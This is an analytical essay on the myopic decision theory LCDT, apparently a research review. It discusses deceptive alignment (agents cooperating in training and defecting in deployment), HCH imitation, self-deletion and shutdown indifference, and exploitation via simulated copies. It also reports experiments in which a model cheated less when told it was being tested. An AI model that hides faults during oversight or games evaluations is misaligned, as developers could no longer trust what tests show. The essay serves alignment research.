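which is highest when cᴹ = 3N / (4(N + M)). The right-hand side is never 0, so the best policy always includes some cooperation. With one training node and ten deployment nodes, c is about 0.76. The agent then has a 24% chance of defecting in training, a 71% chance of defecting in deployment and a 5% chance of never defecting. As M grows with N fixed, c approaches 1, because an agent with many later chances to defect can afford to wait. This makes the case against CDT stronger than Shimi and Hubinger suggested.

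### Why LCDT always defects

An LCDT agent cuts the link from its action to the overseer, so it expects the same result in training whatever it does. In deployment, it still expects to score 4 by defecting. Suppose there is one node of each kind and the agent thinks it is in training with probability t. Training adds the same amount to both scores, so defecting scores higher by 4(1 − t). Even at t = 0.99, the difference is 0.04, so the agent defects.

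The argument needs t to be below 1. An agent certain that it always defects could infer that it had never got past the first node, and so must be in training. Defecting and cooperating would then tie. A fixed prior that gives cooperation some probability avoids this problem, but a prior that has to match what the agent does, as in Taylor's 2016 proposal, would not. So the choice of prior can matter here, although Shimi and Hubinger thought it made no difference in any of their problems.

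A fully aligned AI would always cooperate, but the agent in this problem gains by defecting. It is better for such an agent to always defect, including in training, because its developers can then see that something is wrong. Hubinger explained in the comments that the aim was an agent that defects in deployment if and only if it defects in training. Developers could then adjust it until it behaved well in training, without worrying that the good behaviour was an act.

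One commenter asked how the adjusting would work, since correcting only the faults that people notice could leave the others in place. The reply was that LCDT is meant only to make bad incentives show up during training, not to solve this problem.

Another commenter pointed out that an LCDT agent might not always defect if it suspected it was in a simulation. A hostile agent could simulate 1,000 copies of the LCDT agent and use a program too simple to count as an agent to reward each copy for a particular action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent thinks it is equally likely to be at the training node, at the deployment node or in any one of the 1,000 simulations, and that each copy gets 1 for cooperating. Cooperating then gains 1,000/1,002 on average from the copies and loses 4/1,002 from deployment, so the agent cooperates. The cut doesn't prevent this because no agent node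 lies between a copy's action and its reward. The commenter suggested giving the agent better beliefs about where it might be, or using a different decision theory.

### The rejected variants

Shimi and Hubinger originally meant to propose many myopic decision theories, but LCDT did better than the alternatives they tried. They described four of the alternatives and explained why they rejected them.

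LCDT[N] lets the agent's influence pass through N decision nodes before cutting it. LCDT[0] is LCDT, and the rule turns into CDT as N grows. Even N = 1 brings deception back. In iterated imitation, the direct links from the early choices to the person's last choice survive, so LCDT[1] fails on purpose. In the deception problem, LCDT[1] accounts for its effect on the overseer, so it doesn't always defect.

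Shimi and Hubinger also wrote that LCDT[1] self-modifies in every problem that allows it, except imitation. This makes sense for argmax HCH, where the agent can alter the simulated people directly. It is harder to see why LCDT[1] would self-modify when the approval comes from a formula. Only one decision follows the self-modification in that case, so LCDT[1] has no causal links to cut and should leave itself unmodified, as CDT does.

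Symmetric CDT cuts the links between all decision nodes, including those between other agents. It amounts to using LCDT and expecting every other agent to use it too. The agent can then no longer predict how other agents interact, so it can't model HCH accurately. Suppose a simulated assistant works out that the answer is b, and the person at the top of the tree repeats whatever the assistant reports. HCH answers b in the full model, but under symmetric CDT the agent predicts the top person's answer by averaging over what the assistant might have reported. If the prior makes a and b equally likely, the agent can't tell which to output.

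**Nash LCDT** makes the same cuts as LCDT, but assumes the downstream agents will behave in whatever way leaves the agent worst off. Shimi and Hubinger's first objection was that this makes the agent indifferent in argmax HCH with self-modification and whenever a person gives the approval. In the HCH problem, the simulated people answer at random, so the agent expects to match them half the time whatever it does. But LCDT is indifferent in the same cases, so this is a weak reason to prefer LCDT.

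Their other complaint, that assuming the worst of everyone makes an agent uncompetitive, is more convincing. In the earlier door example, a Nash LCDT robot would assume that the person never opens the door. Forcing the door would score 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4 and waiting would score 0, so the robot would use force even if the person were certain to open it without being asked.

**Nash CDT** also assumes that downstream agents will work against it, but it doesn't cut the links to them, so they can see what it does first. Shimi and Hubinger expected it to have the same problems as Nash LCDT, if not more. For example, when a person gives the approval, the agent expects that person to reject whatever answer it gives.

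## Links to the agent's own later decisions

LCDT treats the agent's later self as another agent, so in the edited model nothing the agent does today can change what it decides tomorrow. In iterated imitation, this helped remove the reason for failing the early rounds. It also keeps the agent from planning to influence its own later decisions, as people do when they write a shopping list.

### Notes and factories

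Suppose an agent knows the combination of a safe today but will have forgotten it by tomorrow, when it gets one chance to open the safe. The contents are worth 10, and writing the combination down reduces the payoff by 1. The agent will certainly open the safe if it has the note and certainly fail if it doesn't. A CDT agent writes the note, because writing it yields 9 and not writing it yields 0.

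The note can help only by changing what the agent does tomorrow, and LCDT cuts that link. If the fixed prior gives writing the note a probability of 0.5, the agent expects to open the safe with probability 0.5 whether or not it writes the note. Writing the note scores 4 and not writing it scores 5, so the agent doesn't write it and the safe stays shut. Any other prior would lead to the same choice, because tomorrow's decision would still add the same amount to both scores. The agent would write the note if an automatic lock could read it, because the note could then open the safe without depending on a later decision.

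A half-built factory can look valuable to an LCDT agent even though a note doesn't. Shimi and Hubinger's *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* describes an agent that starts a paperclip factory because it expects its later self to keep working on it. The number of paperclips depends directly on both the state of the factory and the later decision. LCDT cuts the link from the first step to the later decision but keeps the link from the factory to the paperclips.

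Suppose the first step lowers the agent's score by 1, finishing the product raises it by 10, and the agent's later self finishes it with probability p in the edited model. Starting has an expected score of 10p − 1 and not starting scores 0, so the agent starts if p is above 0.1. If p is 0.9, the expected score for starting is 8.

Shimi and Hubinger thought that such plans need a very specific prior, in which the agent strongly believes it will take the later action. The calculation suggests that a much weaker belief is enough. The agent starts whenever p exceeds the cost of the first step divided by the value of the product, so if the first step costs 1 and the product is worth 1,000, p only has to exceed 0.001. The other condition, that there is no agent on the path from the first step to the product, is more restrictive. An agent that had to persuade builders to put up the factory would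 expect them to behave the same way whatever it said.

### How the prior decides whether a plan starts

The probability p comes from the fixed prior over the agent's present actions, so a plan can be self-fulfilling. Suppose the later self finishes a factory with probability 0.9 if one has been started, and otherwise has nothing to finish. If the prior probability of starting is q, then p = 0.9q, and the agent starts only if q is above 1/9. With q = 0.05, the agent scores starting at −0.55 and doesn't start, but with q = 0.5 it scores starting at 3.5 and starts.

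Taylor's requirement that the prior match what the agent does would not settle the matter, because two different priors meet it. If the prior is that the agent never starts, starting scores −1, so it never starts. If the prior is that it always starts, starting scores 8, so it always does. Someone would have to choose between the two priors on other grounds.

The method of refilling also matters for longer plans. Suppose the factory needs five later decisions, and the agent would make all five correctly if it had taken the first step and none correctly otherwise. The prior probability of starting is 0.5. If the agent refills the five decisions jointly, it expects all five to go right with probability 1/2, and starting scores 4. If it refills them separately, that probability is 1/32, and starting scores about −0.7. Separate refilling therefore discourages plans that need many later decisions.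 This is somewhat like a time horizon, but the effect depends on the number of decisions instead of the number of days.

### Byrnes's dilemma

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a dilemma about the prior in the comments under the post. If the agent is built with a permanent belief that it will do nothing after the present decision, it will never start the factory. But Byrnes expected that a capable system would need to reason in many steps, looking at different aspects of a problem in different ways. An agent that expects to stop a tenth of a second from now has no reason to gather background knowledge or think something through. If the agent instead has a realistic prior, it expects to go on deciding much as it does now, so it can take the first step of a long-term plan and count on its later self to take the next.

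Shimi agreed that this is a problem if people want an LCDT agent to solve problems directly, but he said the agent can still think things through when its task is to simulate another system.

The realistic prior may be a worse option than Byrnes suggested, because a step of reasoning is often more like a note than a factory. An intermediate result is useful because later steps will use it. If each step counts as a separate decision, LCDT cuts the link between them, and the intermediate result looks worthless to the agent under any prior. A realistic prior could then make the agent willing to build the factory again, but not to reason at length. Designers could count a whole stretch of reasoning as a single decision, but LCDT would then leave intact the influence that steps within that stretch have on one another.

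A reader of a later summary of LCDT made the related objection that CDT handles plans with several steps by modelling them as influence on itself. An agent that plans as if it cannot influence itself would therefore lose much of its ability to plan, as well as its motive for self-modification. For example, a robot in a maze with two junctions gets 10 for turning left twice, 6 for turning right twice, and nothing for any other route. At the second junction, it can see which way it turned at the first and will always repeat that turn.

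A CDT robot turns left at the first junction because this will lead it to turn left again at the second. An LCDT robot plans as if its first turn cannot affect its second. If its prior probability of turning left at the second junction is 0.3, turning left now has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 = 3, and turning right has an expected value of 0.7 × 6 = 4.2. The robot therefore turns right, and its best option at the second junction is to turn right again and collect 6. It would have turned left at the first junction if the prior had been above 0.375. Holtman likewise expected LCDT to severely impair planning in standard reinforcement learning problems with many steps, to a degree that depends partly on the prior.

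The reader who made the objection thought LCDT might still work if the agent had a very rich set of possible actions. The agent could then choose a complete plan in one decision, such as a program that builds and runs the factory. This would restore long-term planning without reliance on a later self.

It would also bias the agent towards automation. In the factory example, where the first step costs 1, suppose that p is 0.2 but the later self would in fact finish the job nine times out of ten. Starting by hand scores 1 in the edited model. Installing a machine that is certain to finish the job, for an extra 5, scores 4, so the agent buys the machine even though starting by hand scores 8 in the full model.

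### Deleting itself to free disk space

An agent that plans as if it cannot influence its later self also has no reason to protect that later self. Joe Collman, another commenter, gave the example of an LCDT agent that deletes itself to free up disk space because it assumes its later self will produce the same output regardless. If the disk space is worth 0.01 and the later work is worth 1,000, the edited model includes the 1,000 either way, so deletion scores 0.01 higher.

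Hubinger replied that this was fine, because LCDT is meant to rule out deception, not to produce an aligned agent. Developers would see the deletion in training and could correct it.

This reply works for a temptation that is present in training. Developers could, for example, attach a penalty to the act of deletion that the agent would feel without any agent on the path. But suppose the disk is nearly empty throughout training and fills up only in deployment. The agent then has no reason to delete itself until it is in use. It would not have deceived anyone, and its developers would still be surprised. Collman's own doubt was about how they would find a model that consistently behaves well in training, given that an LCDT agent will accept any amount of damage to its later self for a tiny gain elsewhere. (The same is true of damage to other people's decisions, which comes up later.)

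Collman also noticed that the result depends on how someone draws the graph. If an arrow runs directly from the deletion decision to the available disk space, deletion looks useful. If the arrow instead runs through the amount of space the later agent takes up, and the graph counts that amount as part of the later agent, the cut removes both the benefit and the cost of deletion.

The same indifference can be useful when people want to switch the agent off. An agent that ignores its effect on its later decisions has no incentive to keep itself running so that it can make them. Shimi and Hubinger suggested that LCDT's indifference to self-modification might be related to earlier work on corrigibility (not resisting correction or shutdown), and Holtman confirmed the connection.

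### A bet against the agent's beliefs about itself

Someone who knows how an LCDT agent fills in its later decisions can also take money from it. For example, suppose the agent's program will answer a question tomorrow, and the answer will be "yes" if nobody changes the program. A bookmaker offers the agent 1 to rewrite the program so that it answers "no". If the agent accepts, it can also buy a ticket for 4 that pays 10 if tomorrow's answer is "yes". The agent must decide on both deals at once.

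An LCDT agent with a prior of 1/2 on rewriting the program assigns probability 1/2 to a "yes" whatever it does, so the ticket seems to be worth 5.

| Choice | What an LCDT agent expects | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both deals | 0 | 0 |
| Rewrite only | +1 | +1 |
| Rewrite and buy the ticket | +2 | −3 |

The LCDT agent takes both deals and loses 3. A CDT agent accepts the payment for rewriting the program but refuses the ticket, because it knows the rewritten program will answer "no". The bookmaker has to sell the ticket only to agents that accept the rewrite, because otherwise a CDT agent would leave the program alone, buy the ticket and gain 6.

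An LCDT agent refuses the ticket if the bookmaker offers it after the rewrite, because the cut hides only the effects of the present decision and the rewrite has already happened. But the bookmaker can sell the ticket first and then make a surprise offer of 1 for the rewrite. The agent still accepts, because it expects the rewrite to make no difference to the answer, and it loses 3, as before.

If the agent's prior had to match its behaviour, the agent would refuse the ticket in the original bet. Rewriting gains at least 1 whatever the answer is, so the agent always rewrites, and the matching prior gives "yes" a probability of 0.

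However, the bookmaker can adapt the copying game that a reader devised against Taylor's formula. The agent outputs 0 or 1 today, and its program repeats that digit tomorrow. A ticket costs 4 and pays 10 if the two digits differ. The only matching prior is an even split between 0 and 1. With that prior, the agent values the ticket at 5, so it buys the ticket and loses 4 every time.

Hubinger's reply about self-deletion also applies to these bets, because the agent hides nothing and would lose money just as readily in training. But developers would notice only if someone offered it such bets during training, and a bookmaker waiting for deployment has no reason to do that.

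### How ordinary CDT loses money

Sellers can also exploit CDT agents. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe a seller who offers two boxes for $1 each. A buyer may take one box or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take. She and the buyer both believe her predictions are right 75% of the time.

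At least one box must contain money, so the buyer's probabilities for the two boxes add up to at least 1, and one of them is at least 1/2. The purchase cannot affect yesterday's prediction, so a CDT buyer values that box at $1.50 or more and buys it. But the box the buyer takes contains money only a quarter of the time, so on average it is worth $0.75 and the buyer loses $0.25.

In a second version, the seller offers on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. A CDT agent on Monday treats its own choice on Tuesday like any other uncertain event. It expects to buy a box and lose $0.25, so it pays the $0.20. It has lost money for certain, though it could have lost nothing by refusing both offers.

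An LCDT agent would also buy a box on Tuesday. The purchase doesn't affect the seller's prediction, so LCDT has no causal link to cut there. The agent would refuse to pay on Monday because the seller decides whether to cancel the sale, and the agent believes it can't influence that decision. It would save $0.20 by refusing but lose an average of $0.25 on the purchase.

The LCDT agent loses the rewriting bet because it ignores an effect of its choice, whereas the CDT agent loses because it ignores a correlation between its choice and an earlier prediction. The LCDT agent's bookmaker therefore doesn't need to predict anything, as long as he knows that the agent uses LCDT and has a rough idea of its prior. Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller does need to predict the CDT agent's choice, but only slightly better than chance. If she is right with probability ½ + ε, she can still profit by replacing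 the $3 with an amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε).

A buyer who decides by tossing an unpredictable coin may escape the simple version of the offer, but CDT never rates tossing the coin as strictly better than choosing. A coin wouldn't help against the rewriting bet, because the rewrite changes the program however the agent decided.

Conflicts between a good plan and the separate choices that make it up also predate LCDT. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses another case that depends on a predictor, due to Arif Ahmed. Pressing a button wins $1 if the predictor expected the agent not to press and loses $1 if it expected the agent to press. The agent can then bet that the prediction was right, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't. Under CDT, an agent that thinks the predictor probably expected no press will press. Having pressed, the agent thinks the predictor probably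 predicted this, so it takes the bet. It has now lost $0.50 whatever the prediction was, although it would have lost nothing by neither pressing nor betting.

### Simulated copies

An adversary can also exploit the agent's beliefs about where it is. In the deception problem's example of 1,000 simulated copies, the real agent does what the adversary wants because it may be one of the copies. Johannes Treutlein gave this example in a comment and credited James Lucassen with the idea. Treutlein wondered whether to count it as a failure of myopia, since the agent acts out of concern for things happening at other times and places.

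Newcomb's problem shows why it matters whether the mechanism that gives the reward is an agent. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. CDT normally recommends taking both. But *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers a predictor that simulates the agent. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent, taking only the opaque box gains $1,000,000 if it is the simulation and loses $1,000 if it is real. The average gain is $499,500, so CDT recommends taking only the opaque box.

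Under LCDT, the agent's choice depends on whether an agent or a simple program fills the box. If the predictor watches the simulation and then decides how to fill the box, LCDT cuts the link to that decision. Taking only the opaque box then looks $500 worse on average, so the agent takes both. If a simple program fills the box according to the simulation's choice, LCDT leaves the link in place, and the agent takes only the opaque box. This is why the adversary leaves the rewards to a program. The adversary is an agent, but it decided to set up the program before the copy chose, so the copy's choice has no link to that decision.

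To do this, the adversary needs a working copy of the agent and has to put the copy in a situation that the agent can't distinguish from the real one. The agent also has to give some weight to the possibility that this is happening. The case resembles Xu and Hubinger's button, where doubt about the time step also changed the agent's choice.

Treutlein thought that some trained models might already have suitable beliefs about where they are. The benefit of better beliefs depends on how to count copies, which is disputed. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a predictor who tosses a coin and simulates the agent only if it lands tails. "Halfing" keeps the probability of tails at 1/2 and divides it equally between the simulation and the real agent, so the agent has a 1/4 chance of being the simulation. "Thirding" gives more weight to possibilities that contain more copies, which makes the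 chance 1/3.

The difference is large when there are many copies. If the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that an adversary is running 1,000 copies of it, it assigns a probability of just under 1% to being one of them under halfing, and 91% under thirding.

If the real agent would gain 4 by defecting, then under thirding the adversary can get it to cooperate by promising each copy a little over 0.4. Under halfing, the adversary must promise each copy nearly 400, and adding more copies hardly lowers that amount. But an adversary who controls a simulated world may be able to promise 400 as easily as 0.4, so halfing would protect the agent only if its utility function also limited how large a reward could be.

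Halfing also has a drawback. Cooper and colleagues cite Piccione and Rubinstein's result that, in problems where the only dependence on the agent's choice comes from exact copies, a CDT agent that uses a general form of thirding can always accept the policy that would have been best to fix in advance.

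## Imitating HCH without a motive to deceive

An LCDT agent won't write itself a note or ask anyone to open a door, so it is a poor general assistant. In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Shimi and Hubinger's main argument that it could still be useful is that it could be given a single job, which is to work out what some other system would do and then do the same. They had HCH in mind.

If the person in HCH is trustworthy and the simulated copies don't lead one another astray, the answers should be about as trustworthy as the person and much better thought out. In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2021) explained that people would have to imitate such a process because anything that might be both safe and powerful enough is too inefficient to run directly.

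### Side motives of an ordinary imitator

An obvious plan is to build a powerful optimizer and give it the goal of matching HCH. Hubinger thought most agents with this goal would pick up further goals that serve it, and that these would make the imitation unsafe. An agent might seize more computers to simulate HCH better. Xu and Hubinger had earlier pointed out that an agent could have a motive to imitate HCH badly now to make later imitation easier.

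Suppose, with invented numbers, that an imitator answers one question a day from the same person and scores 1 whenever it gives the answer HCH would give. Today it can give HCH's most likely answer, which matches with probability 0.9, or a dull and discouraging answer, which matches with probability 0.1. If it gives the most likely answer, the person asks hard questions for the next ten days, and the imitator matches HCH on 80% of them. If it gives the dull answer, the person asks easy questions over those days, and the imitator matches HCH on 99%.

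The expected total is 0.9 + 10 × 0.8 = 8.9 for giving the most likely answer and 0.1 + 10 × 0.99 = 10 for giving the dull one. A CDT imitator therefore discourages the person, even though its only goal is accurate imitation.

An LCDT imitator cuts the links from today's answer to the person's later questions and to its own later answers. The next ten days then add the same amount to both totals, so the most likely answer scores 0.8 higher. The motive to seize computers also disappears, because computing power gained by the agent's present action can only improve its later decisions, and it plans as if it cannot affect those.

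According to Hubinger, in a reply to Collman under *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, the imitator can affect only one source of utility without going through an agent. This is the match between its next action and HCH's. It would not delete itself to free disk space, because HCH wouldn't do that and free space has no value of its own to the imitator. It could still put all its ability into the match, including decisions about how to simulate HCH efficiently. (Whether it can make those decisions well when the simulation itself contains agents is a separate difficulty.)

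Hubinger later described the idea more generally, as an objective defined on the agent's output instead of on the state of the world. This requires a "Cartesian boundary", a line between the agent and its surroundings that defines what counts as its action. Hubinger cited a proof by the researcher Alex Turner that the usual incentive to gain resources disappears when an objective depends only on the history of actions and observations. The remaining problems are that the agent might reason superrationally, as in the example of the button, or set up other agents to act on its behalf.

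Hubinger wrote that LCDT "definitely solves all of these problems". That seems too strong given Treutlein's simulated copies, because an adversary could make a different answer count as the match in each copy.

### The imitator's goal and HCH's goals

An imitator of HCH has to reason about the distant future whenever HCH would. Suppose an engineer asks for a plan to look after a bridge for fifty years, and HCH has a 0.7 probability of recommending that the bridge be repainted and a 0.3 probability of recommending that its cables be replaced. To predict these probabilities, the imitator has to work out what HCH would conclude about the bridge's rust several decades from now.

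In doing so, the imitator may discover that new cables would keep the bridge standing for an extra twenty years, for a reason HCH would probably miss. An agent with the goal of preserving the bridge would recommend the cables. The imitator recommends repainting, because that matches HCH with probability 0.7, compared with 0.3 for the cables. Its calculations cover the whole fifty years, but the state of the bridge affects its choice only through what HCH would say. The engineer also gets advice no better than HCH's, even when the imitator could give better advice.

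Shimi drew the same distinction in the comments under *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*. The imitator may give a deceptive answer if the system it imitates would give one, but it has no reason to add deception of its own. Shimi preferred this to inferring HCH's goals and optimizing for them, because strong optimization of an imperfect estimate of someone's goals tends to go wrong. Training on recorded examples is not possible either, since HCH has never run, but an agent that builds a model of its target can imitate a process that exists only as a description.

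Shimi was less sure than Hubinger that HCH would be free of deception, but expected LCDT to help even if it weren't. An LCDT imitator has no motive to hide how its simulation works, so people might be able to study the simulation and find the deception in it. A commenter objected that the agent only has to run its model of HCH, not understand it, and could be little more than a wrapper around an opaque program. Shimi replied that a competitive agent would need a detailed causal model, in which people could at least find the part that represents the human. LCDT does remove the motive for concealment, but it doesn't by itself make the model readable.

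### The training and deployment guarantee

Hubinger's aim is an agent that misbehaves in deployment if and only if it misbehaves in training. Developers could trust such an agent's good behaviour in training, and they would know that the faults they saw there were worth correcting, because the agent would otherwise carry them into deployment.

LCDT supports this by making the agent choose its actions without regard to whether an overseer will respond to them. The overseer need not be a person. If a program did all the scoring and modification in the grid robot's case, the cut would still remove the robot's reason to wait, because the robot's own later moves are also agent nodes.

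In the plan Hubinger published in November 2021, developers first obtain a model they know is not deceptive. They then test it on many examples and retrain it wherever it fails, until it appears to do the right thing. A commenter called leogao summarized the reasoning as being that a model with a bad goal is much less likely to escape notice by luck than by trying to.

Suppose a flaw appears in one in 10,000 situations, and the developers test situations drawn at random from those the agent will meet in use. After 10,000 tests, there is a 37% chance that they have never seen the flaw. After 50,000 tests, the chance is below 1%. But if the agent can recognize tests and hides the flaw in all of them, no number of tests will reveal it.

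The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The agent follows LCDT in training and deployment, and its model labels every overseer as an agent.
- Training includes the temptations that the agent will meet later. Hubinger's own claim covers only "similar situations", which excludes cases like the disk that fills up only in deployment.
- Developers recognize misbehaviour when they see it. An LCDT agent makes no effort to conceal a fault from them, but it has no reason to point one out either.
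- Incentives that don't pass through agents are the same in training and deployment.

The last assumption is easy to overlook. Suppose a shortcut gives an agent 3 units of utility, and an automatic check takes away 5 whenever it detects the shortcut, but the check runs only in training. If the penalty follows from the shortcut without passing through anyone else's decision, an LCDT agent scores the shortcut at −2 in training and 3 in deployment. It therefore avoids the shortcut in training and takes it in deployment, without trying to mislead anyone.

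An agent whose utility depends only on how well it matches HCH avoids this problem, as long as nobody adds the penalty to its utility. The guarantee is therefore more plausible for the imitator than for LCDT agents in general.

### Models that recognize tests

Models that behave differently in tests and in use are now a practical problem. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

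The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. But a developer who tested Fable 5.2 only with the extra line would have underestimated its cheating by a factor of about five. If the line affects cheating only because it suggests that someone will read and act on the results, an LCDT agent would cheat equally often with and without it.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared six models on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. The gap was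 largest in the models that most often misstated the test's purpose.

LCDT would not remove this kind of gap, because a model can misunderstand a task without trying to influence anyone. The two results also concern different parts of Hubinger's guarantee. Fable 5.2 behaved better when it had reason to think it was in a test, which is the dangerous case. The models that Hsu and Arnesen studied behaved worse in tests, so developers might waste effort on faults that rarely appear in use.

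### Whether far-reaching results need a far-seeing agent

Hubinger wrote the November 2021 post in response to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who was much more pessimistic about aligning systems built with current methods. The first of the eight steps in Hubinger's plan was to describe a simple, natural class of agents that can do everything people might want from advanced AI and never have a reason to deceive. Hubinger guessed that these would be myopic agents, and offered LCDT to show that such agents are possible. Hubinger expected the second step, finding a way to tell whether a given model belongs to the class, to be the hardest.

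Yudkowsky thought all the difficulty was in the first step, and compared discussing the rest to discussing what to do after putting a bell on the cat. To make a decisive difference, an AI would have to do something like design a system of microscopic machines that works as intended over hours and days. Yudkowsky argued that this work is itself far-sighted, whatever the parts of the AI look like. A computer isn't short-sighted just because its transistors have no model of the future.

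Another commenter, TekhneMakre, restated this as a kind of conservation law, and Yudkowsky endorsed the restatement. If an AI's plans reliably bring about chosen results far in the future, then something must have reasoned about those results. Turner later argued for the law. If either of two roads to a shop may be closed, someone who wants to be sure of getting there needs a plan that responds differently to each closure. A plan to change the world must handle far more obstacles, so whatever produces it must take them into account.

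Hubinger accepted all of this and said it didn't conflict with myopia in the intended sense. An imitator of HCH would do the far-reaching reasoning, but it would choose its output to match HCH's. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, identified the exact disagreement. Hubinger agreed that the important problems are non-myopic, but maintained that a myopic solver can solve them.

Donald Hobson suggested in the same thread that the AI doesn't need to do all the far-reaching reasoning. Human engineers could do the long-term planning and use brute-force search for narrow parts of the design, such as the arrangement of 100 atoms that best transmits a turning force.

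The conservation law shows that long-range reasoning has to happen somewhere, but not that whatever does the reasoning must choose its output to bring about long-range results. The imitator in the bridge example doesn't. TekhneMakre also argued that a system able to reason this way is only a small change away from one that uses the reasoning for its own ends. Hubinger agreed that this would happen by default, but not that it had to, so the remaining disagreement is about what training would produce.

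### Too weak or too dangerous

The commenter dxu put Yudkowsky's case as a dilemma, noting that the views were not necessarily dxu's own. An imitator is too weak if it fails to capture what makes its target useful, and no safer than the target if it captures the target completely. On this view, deception is one of many strategies that a capable planner can find, and separating it from the useful ones would be as hard as the whole alignment problem.

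Hubinger replied that a model imitating something deceptive will of course deceive, so people should train it to imitate something that isn't deceptive. Imitation is meant to make a safe but unusable process usable. Byrnes added that this is more than a gain in efficiency. HCH is an idea, not a trained model, and turning it into one can introduce new dangers, such as a model that plans around its own training. Myopic imitation is supposed to prevent those dangers.

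This answers the objection that imitation gains nothing. But dxu then asked why anyone should expect to find a process that is both powerful and free of deception, which is harder to dismiss. HCH's ability to think of deceptive strategies doesn't show that it would use them, because an honest person can think of lies without telling them. Nobody knows, though, whether an enormous tree of copies of that person would stay honest when each copy sees only a small part of the problem. LCDT doesn't affect this, because it removes only the motives to deceive that the imitator would add.

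### Errors in the copy

Edouard Harris, another participant, restated the proposal using the example of a clever, trusted man called Bob. If people could simulate Bob at a million times normal speed, he would have a million years to think in one year. Since they can't simulate his brain, they train a model to imitate his behaviour and run the model faster instead. Myopia is meant to keep the imitation from introducing deception. Harris thought the main objection would be that a Bob who deserves that much trust is hard to find.

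Yudkowsky objected that nobody would have an accurate enough imitation of Bob until many years after other AI systems had ended the world, and that imperfect imitations would kill everyone if people scaled them up to do vast amounts of work. Harris took this to mean that random copying errors would be enough to kill everyone, without hostile intent, and Yudkowsky said this was closer to the point.

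Hubinger agreed with Yudkowsky that a model that merely behaves like Bob on the training examples could have a different goal. He proposed instead a model that tries to match what an amplified Bob would do. Such a model would use its abilities to reduce its errors, and any errors that remained would not be part of a plan.

That deals with hostile errors but not ordinary ones. Xu and Hubinger themselves wrote that any imperfect imitation would be unsafe. In a comment on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Holtman warned that the structure of HCH may make this worse, because mistakes in the model of one person can build up through the tree. If an answer depends on 100 simulated people and each has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. The others might catch the mistake or build on it. Another commenter hoped that a model with a realistic view of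 its own accuracy would become less certain as errors accumulated, instead of confidently giving a wrong answer.

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter are more optimistic about imitation. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, they observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would allow human extinction if they had it. An AI that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of a human, and a highly advanced imitator should imitate humans well.

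Cohen and Hutter also answer an older argument by Yudkowsky, that good prediction requires choosing what to think about, and that whatever part of the predictor makes these choices has the goal of predicting accurately and could pursue it by taking over the world's resources. They reply that, in this part's experience, its choices have only affected the computation it belongs to. A model in which those choices have no effect outside the computation is simpler and fits that experience equally well, so the part is unlikely to form plans for the outside world. LCDT would remove some of the same motives by rule, whereas Cohen and Hutter expect them not to arise.

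Their argument is much stronger for an imitator of one person than for an imitator of HCH. People have a long record of human behaviour to compare an imitation with, but no record of what an endless tree of humans would do. Wentworth similarly argued in the 2021 thread that an accurate imitation of people doing alignment research is about as safe as the people themselves, but that this argument is weaker if HCH replaces their ordinary work. Wentworth expected HCH to be less safe and less capable.

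### Targets stronger than HCH

Hubinger also thought HCH was probably too weak for the tasks Yudkowsky had in mind. The solution would be to give a myopic agent a more demanding target, and he thought many such targets would be safe for a myopic optimizer.

One candidate was imitative generalization, in which the agent outputs the hypothesis h that maximizes

P_HCH(h) · P(data | h).

The first factor is the probability HCH would give the hypothesis before seeing the data, and the second is how well the hypothesis predicts the data. Suppose a crop is failing, and HCH gives a probability of 0.6 to a fungus and 0.4 to poor soil. The agent has millions of sensor readings, which are three times as likely if the cause is poor soil as if it is a fungus. Multiplying the two factors gives poor soil a score of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, against 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for the fungus, so the agent favours poor soil. The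 agent has used more data than HCH could, but HCH's judgement still limits which explanations the agent will accept.

Whether this works under LCDT depends on how someone draws the graph. If HCH assigns probabilities to all the hypotheses in advance, the agent's output doesn't affect them, so LCDT has no link to cut. If HCH instead reads the agent's chosen hypothesis and rates it, LCDT cuts the link to the rating. The agent would then choose whichever hypothesis fits the data best, even if HCH would find it absurd.

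Hubinger's other example was AI safety via market making, in which models trade on predictions of what a person will come to believe. Hubinger suspected that a myopic trader would not deceive anyone but might exploit flaws in human approval, and called this a serious problem. LCDT would also work poorly for any trader that must change the person's mind to profit, because the trader would expect its arguments to have no effect.

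Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting*, from April 2026, proposes a way to get long-term forecasts from a model that cares only about results people can check soon. At each step, the model predicts the forecast it will make at the next step, and that next forecast determines its reward. Only the last forecast's reward depends on the distant event itself. If F_t is the forecast at step t, an accurate forecaster should set F_t to its expected value of F_{t+1}. For example, if next year's forecast has a 75% chance of being 0.1 and a 25% chance of being 0.5, this year's should be 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.2.

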